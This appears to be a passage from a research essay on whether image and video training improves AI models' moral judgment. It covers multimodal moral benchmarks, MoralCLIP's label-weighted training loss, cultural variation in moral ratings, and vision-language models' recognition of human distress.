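The three strongest models scored higher with the pictures, and the four weakest scored lower. mPLUG-Owl2 was second only to GPT-5 on the descriptions, so its low score with pictures probably reflects trouble recognizing what was happening in them rather than a lack of moral knowledge.

Yan and colleagues used the descriptions to sort models' mistakes. They counted an error as visual if the model got the item right from the description but wrong from the picture, and as moral if it got both wrong. Larger models made fewer visual errors than smaller ones but about as many moral errors. Better perception thus raised the scores without much improving moral judgment.

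Even the strongest models' gains may have little to do with seeing suffering. The researchers made the acceptable version of each scene in the judgment task by changing only the speech bubble. In one example, a boy points at a teammate who has just missed a goal and says either "Haha! You missed it!" or "Let's try again." The picture shows the setting, but whether the boy is being cruel depends on what he says.

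### Whether a description can replace the picture

These results offer some support for the view that a good description can replace a picture. With captions, the models remained sensitive to the number of lives at stake, and the weaker models made better moral judgments from descriptions than from pictures. According to the information argument, a picture adds nothing if all its relevant information is already in the text.

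When a description replaces a picture, whoever writes it has to recognise any distress in the scene. "A man is crouching in the shower" leaves out that he is crying, and someone can only write "a man is crying in the shower" after noticing that he is. This made little difference in the sacrifice dilemmas, because the numbers were already in the text. It would matter a good deal on a video call with a patient who says she is fine but looks distressed.

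For training, the case for descriptions is stronger, because novelists and diarists have already done much of the noticing, though not all of it.

Video could be harder to replace with text than still images are, since it shows what led up to a moment and how a person reacted. In a small trial by Yan and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 84% of 50 scenarios correctly from video and 76% from still images, a difference of only four scenarios. The trial did not compare video with written accounts of the same events.

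### Training on moral images

Condez, Tavares and Magalhães (2025), in *MoralCLIP*, varied the training and not just the input. They trained CLIP further on 15,000 captioned images, most of them morally charged, such as scenes of care or harm. One version learned only from the images and captions, with CLIP's usual loss. Another also learned from labels that recorded which moral foundations each item upheld or violated. Its loss was

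$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{CLIP}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{moral}}$$

where λ sets the weight of the moral part. L_moral penalises the model when an image and a caption are closer together or further apart than their labels warrant. If A and B are the two sets of labels, their moral similarity is

$$2\,\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|} - 1$$

The similarity is 1 for identical sets of labels and −1 for sets with no labels in common. If an image is labelled "care" and "loyalty" and a caption is labelled only "care", they share one label out of two, so their similarity is 0.

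Condez and colleagues tested the models by taking one item at a time, ranking the others by their closeness to it, and checking whether those that shared a moral label with it came first. The scores below are out of 100.

| Training | Ranking images by an image | Ranking captions by a caption |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 42.1 | 38.7 |
| Morally charged images and captions | 43.0 | 41.1 |
| The same images and captions, with moral labels | 65.5 | 58.6 |

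The best version trained with labels, which also used altered copies of the images, scored 71.7 for images and 61.8 for captions. Without labels, the gain for images was about as large as the standard error of each score, so it may be due to chance. Training on more scenes of care and harm did little to bring morally similar scenes together, while labels showing which scenes people consider morally alike helped much more.

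The study has no text-only comparison, so the gains from labels don't show that images were necessary. The same labels might have improved a text encoder trained on captions alone. The collection was also tiny compared with CLIP's original 400 million pairs, and a much larger number of unlabelled images might have had more effect.

A classifier, not people, produced most of the labels. In a check on 200 images, the classifier's agreement with the majority of human raters was moderate for care (0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and barely above chance for authority (0.02). The ranking test used items with human ratings, so classifier errors probably didn't inflate the scores.

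### Whose values the data record

Moral labels record the judgments of particular people. The human raters in the same check agreed with one another only moderately about care (0.42) and hardly at all about fairness (0.18). Condez and colleagues acknowledge that averaging such ratings into one label erases differences between cultures. Wynn and colleagues used moral scores from English-speaking internet users in the United States, and warn against treating those scores as a test of whether a model is moral.

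In *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), Awad and colleagues asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries than elsewhere. A model that lost its preference for the young when given a picture would therefore move away from the average view in some countries and toward it in others.

Yan and colleagues made a Chinese version of their benchmark and tested four models on it. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.726 to 0.563 and GPT-5's from 0.771 to 0.713. These drops could reflect cultural differences, the translation of scenarios that came from English-language research, or the models' weaker grasp of moral terms in Chinese. Every model received pictures in both versions, so the comparison doesn't show whether visual training helps with cultural values.

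Multimodal training could help or harm a model's understanding of human values. Mourners wear white in some places and black in others, and pictures from both would give a model a better idea of what grief looks like. But if nearly all its pictures of white dresses came from Western weddings, it might mistake a funeral where people wear white for a celebration. Text can have the same bias, but a writer who describes a funeral usually says that it is one.

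### Recognising distress, judging that it matters and acting

To help someone in distress, a model has to recognise the distress, judge that it matters and act on that judgment. Perceptual cues are most directly relevant to recognising the distress.

In *Vision Language Models as Values Detectors*, Abbo and Belpaeme (2024) showed 14 researchers and professors 12 generated pictures of life at home and asked what was relevant in each. For a child crying alone in a bedroom, the most common answer was that the child was in distress. Abbo and Belpaeme then asked five vision-language models what needed attention in each picture.

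The best model, LLaVA 34B, gave the most common human answer 42% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 33% of the time. In response to the picture of the man crying in the shower, one model stressed the importance of keeping the bathroom clean. The test doesn't show whether the model failed to recognise the man's distress or recognised it but didn't give it priority.

Some of the disagreements reflected well on the models. When the picture showed a woman who had slipped on a bathroom floor, most people only pointed out the woman or her position, while most models' responses expressed concern for her health. Abbo and Belpaeme counted this as a mismatch, so their scores understate how often the models detected that someone might need help. With only 12 pictures, they found no significant difference between the five models.

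A model can recognise distress without treating it as a reason to help. In Wynn and colleagues' game, the program learned to value whatever the feedback rewarded. If the researchers subtracted every rating from 100, so that callous actions scored highest, the same formula's predictions would flip around the midpoint too. The program would then learn cruelty with the help of the same human-like similarities that help it learn compassion. Wynn and colleagues accept that people could misuse their approach to teach harmful values.

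People can also understand distress without caring about it. A swindler who phones a grandmother and pretends that her grandson is in jail understands distress very well, and a richer concept of it would only make him better at swindling people. How much weight a model gives to distress depends largely on what its training rewards, and training on captioned photographs or ordinary prose doesn't reward it for helping anyone.

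Sound moral judgment does not guarantee good conduct either. In the MM-MoralBench tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly judged whether behaviour was wrong 73% of the time, and GPT-4o 72%. But when each model had to speak as the character by choosing between two lines, GPT-4o chose the acceptable one 86% of the time and Gemini only 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Choosing between two lines is very different from real conduct, and some weaker models' choices depended heavily on the order of the options.

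A model's behaviour can also change while its concepts stay the same. Researchers have altered models' behaviour by steering them along emotion vectors, without teaching them anything new. Llama 3.2 90B took account of how many people would die in a dilemma when it received the dilemma as text but not when it received it as an image, even though its weights were the same. Richer concepts from multimodal training would not prevent that kind of failure unless the model also learned to apply them consistently to text and images.
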